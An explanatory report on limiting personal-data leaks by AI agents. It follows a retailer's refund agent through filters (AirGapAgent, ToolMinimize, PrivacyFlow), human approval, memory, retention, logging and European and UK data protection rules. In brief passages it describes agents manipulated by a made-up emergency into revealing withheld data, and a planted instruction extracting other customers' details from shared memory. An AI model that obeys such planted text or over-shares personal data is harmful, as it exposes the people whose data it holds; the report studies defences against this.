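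Writing such rules for every task takes a lot of work. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose the fields instead. This selector model reads the task and the user's data, then picks the fields the task requires. A separate model exchanges messages with the outside party and receives only those fields. The selector never receives the outside party's messages, so the outside party can't use them to make it release more.

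A test of the selector used invented user profiles and an outside party that asked a single question. An ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it was supposed to withhold. When the outside party made up an emergency, such as an alien invasion, that figure fell to 45%. With the selector, the agent protected 97% under the same attack but was slightly less useful.

The models are old, and the profiles were neat lists of labelled fields, unlike a customer's email. The selector can also leave out information the task turns out to need, and the agent then has to go back to the user.

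### Rewriting what the agent sends

A filter can also screen the values an agent is about to pass to a tool. In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), an agent checking the weather near a user's cancer hospital sends the weather service the hospital's name and street address, although the service only needs the city. The paper's filter looks for sensitive details in each tool call, then deletes any the tool doesn't need or replaces them with something vaguer, such as "New York, NY".

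The filter gives each call a privacy cost, which adds up the following product for every sensitive detail:

privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × unneeded)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for software on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data protection contract. The last factor is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. The hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4, and its street address and postcode have a sensitivity of 3 each, so the weather request's total score is 10 before rewriting and 0 afterwards. If the refund agent sends a diagnosis to a courier under contract (exposure 0.8), the score is 4 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2.

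Li and Xu compared several defences on 60 scripted scenarios with simulated agents:

| Defence | Average privacy cost | Scenarios in which the tool still got what it needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 100% |
| Redacting names, numbers and similar patterns | 4.29 | 100% |
| Blocking every call with highly sensitive data | 0.47 | 3% |
| ToolMinimize | 0.59 | 100% |

Blocking protected the most data but made the agent almost useless. Redaction left more data exposed, partly because a hospital's name doesn't look like personal data, even though it suggests an illness.

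The ToolMinimize filter cut the privacy cost of 307 tool calls by 81% to 92%, with a typical delay of under two milliseconds. The calls came from real models, all of which are now old. In a separate end-to-end test, 16 of 20 tasks still worked. The other four failed because they needed map directions and the filter had removed the address.

The score overstates the reduction because it counts only the details that the filter detects. The basic version recognised 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. An add-on raised this to 73.9% and took another 26 milliseconds, but more than a quarter of these identifiers would still get through.

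Free text is the hardest part for the refund agent. Suppose the agent writes "Customer has Parkinson's, please allow five minutes at the door" in an optional notes field on the courier's form. The basic filter deletes optional fields that contain sensitive data, so the driver would never see the request to wait. If the retailer marked the field as necessary, the filter would leave the diagnosis in. Li and Xu offer a slower check, which adds about 0.8 seconds per call and uses a language model to remove only the details that the task doesn't need.

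### Checking the plan, or just asking the model

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction to protect privacy, but its effect is unpredictable. In another test by Li and Xu, with 20 everyday requests, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained unneeded personal details. An explicit instruction with examples reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. Staab and colleagues tested newer models and found that an instruction changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse.

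Training may prevent more inappropriate disclosures than prompting does. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) reports substantially fewer such disclosures, including on the PrivacyLens benchmark, after models were trained on about 700 invented examples to judge what is appropriate to share. Organisations can use this method only if they are able to train the model.

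Staab and colleagues had more success with a defence called PrivacyFlow, which makes the agent plan before it acts. For each piece of data in the plan, the model notes where the data came from, whom it concerns and who would receive it. It then considers what each recipient could work out by combining the data with what they already know. For example, a hospital's billing office that receives the words "medical hardship" could look up the patient's records. Finally, the model approves the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

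PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80% on their benchmark of task sequences:

| Model | Leak-free tasks, before and after | Leak-free sequences, before and after | Average task score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% → 96.6% | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% → 95.0% | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% → 93.4% | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 |
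| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% → 95.1% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% → 90.7% | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% → 94.0% | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 |

Even with the defence, 18% to 41% of sequences contained a leak. The defence also made Gemini 3.8 Flash take 3.9 times as long and use 2.9 times as many tokens.

Much of the lost usefulness looks avoidable. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 240 tasks with PrivacyFlow that it had completed without it. In 201 of these, the agent leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow, so the safeguard prevented no leaks. Usually the plan had left out a detail that the task required.

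The approved plan is also only guidance, because no software stops the agent from sending something else. An organisation could combine the plan with a filter like ToolMinimize, which acts on the call itself.

### When a person should approve

The AEPD recommends human approval for actions that are irreversible, unusual or high in impact, such as sending a message, making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also offers a "rule of 2" as a minimum standard, adapted from a 2021 rule for browser security. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

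- It processes input that the organisation doesn't control.
- It can access sensitive information.
- It can act automatically.

The refund agent has all three, because anyone can email it, it reads customers' records and it pays refunds. The retailer could have staff approve the agent's actions, but requiring approval only for refunds above £100 wouldn't satisfy the rule, because the agent would still pay smaller refunds without approval. The retailer could instead keep personal data from the agent, but most claims would then be impossible to decide. It could also accept claims only through channels whose content it can verify.

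The rule mainly addresses attacks. An agent that takes instructions only from trusted staff has only two of the properties, so it passes, but it could still send a diagnosis to a courier by mistake. The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point focused on cybersecurity.

Approval also takes staff time, and how much depends heavily on the model. In tests by Staab and colleagues, PrivacyFlow consulted a simulated user on 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. If each consultation took one minute, 10,000 tasks would require about five hours of staff time with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 149 hours with GPT-5.4.

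Counting approved requests as successes raised the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that were leak-free and reasonably useful from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the simulated user accepted most proposals, so the increase doesn't show that real people would catch leaks. The AEPD advises organisations to audit how well their reviewers perform, and to give them the authority, information and time to overrule the agent.

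### Pseudonyms, separate memories and deletion dates

A pseudonym replaces a person's identity with a code. The retailer's software could give the model "Customer 4821" and insert the real name only when it books the courier. The model's supplier would see the complaint without the name. This takes little effort, but a diagnosis, a town and an unusual order might still identify the customer. The data also remains personal data in law as long as the retailer can link the code to the person. The AEPD recommends using pseudonyms in logs too. It also recommends single-use codes when an agent contacts outside services, so that those services can't build a profile of the user.

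Separate memories keep one customer's details out of another's case. The AEPD describes a customer service agent that stores every case in one shared memory. A customer could use a planted instruction to extract other people's information from it. The AEPD recommends dividing memory by purpose, case or user, as strictly as the risk requires. The refund agent could keep a private memory for each open case and a shared one for lessons about products and policies. It could then learn from a past case only after a person or software had turned that case into a lesson without personal details.

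Retention limits reduce how much a breach can expose. If the agent handles 10,000 claims a month and the retailer keeps full transcripts for two years, an intruder could read about 240,000 of them. If the retailer keeps them for only a month, the intruder could read about 10,000, which is 96% fewer. But staff then can't consult the transcript when a customer complains in the third month. The AEPD therefore advises setting a separate period for each category of data.

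These measures have clear benefits by design, but the tests above didn't measure their effect on leaks. None of them stops an agent from over-sharing within a single open case.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Take a procedure *M* that adds random noise, and two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

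P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

With ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, so someone who sees the result can learn little about that person from it.

Differential privacy suits statistics. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 10,000 customers reported a cracked kettle, and the retailer wants to publish the number. Each customer changes the count by at most one, so noise with an average size of one is enough for ε = 1. The published figure might be 199 or 202, which is just as useful.

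Adding noise to data doesn't suit a task about one customer. To hide the price of a single order, which could be anything from £0 to £200, the same method needs noise with an average size of £200, so the agent would refund a random amount. Li and Xu note that values such as email addresses and dates have fixed formats, which leave no room for noise. Bagdasarian and colleagues add that such methods make data less precise even when the recipient should have the exact value.

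Differentially private training limits how far each example can change the model and adds noise to every update. The model then depends very little on any one email, so it is less likely to memorise and repeat it. The developer has to choose what the guarantee covers, such as a single email or all of a customer's emails. If it covers single emails with ε = 1, adding or removing one email changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For a customer who wrote five emails, that limit rises to e⁵, or about 148. The method also makes rare facts harder to learn, because a fact that appears in only a few documents looks much like one person's data. It has no effect on what an agent reads during a task, so a model trained this way could still forward a customer's diagnosis to a courier.

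### What the refund agent needs

The refund agent requires different data at each step, so the retailer can set limits for each step rather than for the whole case:

| Step | Data the agent needs | Data it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the claim | Order number, product, price, delivery date, description or photo of the damage | Date of birth, unrelated orders, marketing profile |
| Check for a recall | Model and batch number | Anything about the customer |
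| Book the courier | Name, address, phone number, "allow five minutes at the door" | Diagnosis, price, the customer's email |
| Pay the refund | Order number, amount, a code for the original card | Full card number, the complaint |
| Save a lesson | Product, fault, policy version, outcome | Name, address, diagnosis |

The email is the exception, because the agent has to read all of it to find out what the customer wants. The retailer could have one component read the email and pass on only the fields in the middle column.

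The GDPR does not set fixed retention periods for data like this. The ones below are illustrative, and the retailer would have to justify its own:

| Record | What it contains | How long the retailer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Order number, amount, date | As long as tax law requires, usually six years in the UK |
| Decision record | The values used, their sources and versions, the outcome and any approval | 12 months |
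| Full prompts and outputs | Everything the model read and wrote, including the email | 30 days, with restricted access |
| Case memory | Notes on an open claim | Until the claim closes |
| Shared memory | Lessons without customer details | Until a review every six months |
| Model supplier's log | The origin and type of each request, but not its content | 30 days |

The 12-month limit on keeping decision records should reflect how late customers complain. If nearly all complaints arrive within six months, the retailer would find it hard to justify keeping the records longer.

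### Where agents strain the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it apply to agents as they do to other software. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

Purpose limitation means an organisation collects personal data for a specific purpose and doesn't use it in incompatible ways. The ICO warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly, to cover anything an open-ended agent might do. A purpose such as "customer service" would allow the refund agent almost any use of the data, whereas "deciding refund claims and arranging collections" is specific enough for staff to judge whether a web search may mention a customer's illness. The AEPD notes that replacing a clerk with an agent doesn't require a new legal basis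 if the data and services stay the same. But if the data also goes to a model supplier, the organisation has to tell customers.

Data minimisation is also a duty under the GDPR, and agents make it harder to meet because they create data as well as collect it. The refund agent might infer a disability from a request to wait at the door, even if the customer mentions no diagnosis. Health data has extra legal protection, and the ICO advises organisations to assess whether their agents could infer it.

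The duty of accuracy covers the mistyped delivery date because the date is part of a customer's record. Once the retailer knows about the error, it has to correct the date promptly. It also needs to correct the refusal and the complaints agent's records that were based on it.

Customers can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and the AEPD states that using an agent should not weaken these rights. These requests are harder to fulfil when the data sits in several memories and logs, some of them at other companies. The retailer needs a way to search all of them by customer before the first request arrives.

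The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant clearly counts, but refusing a £45 refund is less clear, because the sum is small but the customer may have a legal right to it. Where the restriction applies, people can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. New UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. They permit more of these decisions than the EU rules do, but still require these safeguards. If the retailer offers a staff review of every refusal, the review needs to be genuine and done by someone who can overturn the result.

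The law assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller for refunds, and its model supplier is normally a processor. But if the supplier uses customers' emails to train its own models, it acts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. In its report summary, the ICO lists problems determining who is a controller and who is a processor along the supply chain as one of the new risks from agents.

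### Guidance, early views and the Irish statement

Regulators' documents on agents differ in authority. The AEPD's document is guidance on how to comply with existing law, but the ICO's January report is not guidance. The ICO's *Next steps* describes the report as early-stage thinking that readers should not take as the ICO's regulatory expectations. Even so, the law firm Skadden suggests in *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) that companies measure themselves against it.

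On 8 October 2026, the ICO published its current reading of the law on agents and asked companies for evidence by 20 November. The document isn't binding, but according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), the evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its national AI and digital council (CIANum) argue in an exploratory note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (20 July 2026), that agents weaken users' control over where their data goes. According to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, an agent's lasting memory builds up a detailed picture of the user while the data spreads across many other agents. Users may then not know whom to ask for a correction. CNIL and CIANum recommend separate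 memories, human oversight of critical actions and a "kill switch" to stop an agent.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ICO report on agents | January 2026 | Early views |
| AEPD guidelines | February 2026 | Guidance |
| CNIL and CIANum note | July 2026 | Early views, not binding |
| ICO call for evidence | October 2026 | Current reading of the law, not binding |
| Irish statement on training | December 2026 | Regulator's position, backed by possible enforcement |

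Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It covers safety and accountability more broadly, but it has much in common with the Spanish guidance, including recommendations to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. On 4 December 2026, it announced that several companies, which it didn't name, had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. After talks with the regulator, the companies committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR and says it will take further action if necessary.

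The regulator is also concerned about people who never agreed to let an agent use their data. If someone connects an agent to their email account, it can read messages from friends, patients or customers who probably don't know it exists. The account holder's consent doesn't settle whether the agent may read those people's messages. The companies' commitments don't settle this either, because they cover training and not what an agent may read to carry out a task. Several companies also made commitments about training on health and other specially protected data, but the regulator's talks on that subject continue.

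### More context or less data?

An agent often needs context to do its job, but the law requires organisations to limit the personal data they use. Many of the companies and experts that the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can access for each purpose. Others preferred to give it wide access from the start so that it could learn and personalise its work.

A reasonable compromise, which some have suggested, is to start with narrow access and widen it as the agent proves reliable. During a task, the agent can request another data field and give a reason. For example, an agent that handles refunds would start without the customer's earlier claims and request them only if the photo of the damage looked suspicious.

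The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow halved the leaks and lowered the average task score by only 0.03, so an agent can share much less and still do most of its work. The larger losses with other models, and the failed map directions, show that the result depends on the model and the task. The tests with competing statements also showed that more context doesn't always help. None of these experiments directly compared staged access with full access, so the retailer would have to test both on a sample of past claims.

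### Logs that don't become a second database

A record that traces a refund to its sources can also contain everything the customer wrote. The retailer can reduce this by logging a reference, such as "order row 5518, version 3", instead of copying the row. Staff need the version number to identify what the agent saw, because the row may change later. The AEPD also recommends that shared components, such as the language model, log only the origin and type of a request. The organisation then records the content separately for each purpose, under its own retention limits.

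A plain hash of a date of birth offers little protection, because there are only about 36,500 dates in a century and a computer can try them all in an instant. The retailer should add a long random secret to each value before hashing it.

This also helps reconcile tamper detection with deletion. If each log entry contains the hash of the one before, the retailer can detect tampering, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. The retailer can instead store the personal content outside the chain and keep in the chain only a hash computed from the content and a secret. When it deletes the content and the secret, the chain stays intact, and nobody can work out the content from the hash.

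The drawback is that once the content is gone, staff can no longer see why the agent made a decision. The short decision record is therefore important because it keeps the few values that mattered. The experiments on filters didn't test logging, so the case for this design rests on how it works rather than on measured results.

### Deleting copies and summaries

Suppose the customer asks the retailer to delete the diagnosis. It may be in the inbox, the prompt log, the case notes, the courier's booking, a backup and a summary of 20 cases. Provenance links let software find the copies inside the company, but the retailer has to ask the courier to delete its copy. The retailer can keep records that the law requires, such as the payment, but they shouldn't contain the diagnosis.

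Removing a personal detail from a summary is harder, because a model may have blended it into a general lesson. The most thorough solution is to delete the summary and write a new one from the other 19 cases, but the retailer may have already deleted those cases under its own retention limits. It is therefore better to keep personal details out of shared lessons from the start, and to check each lesson before storing it.

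The retailer could also avoid storing summaries. In the experiment on temporary guidance, agents that discarded their advice after each task did better than agents that kept it, which suggests that storing fewer copies needn't make an agent worse. The agents that discarded their advice still kept records of past attempts, so the retailer would have to remove personal details from those records too.

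Deletion can't reliably reach a trained model, so the retailer should require its model supplier, by contract, not to train on customers' emails.
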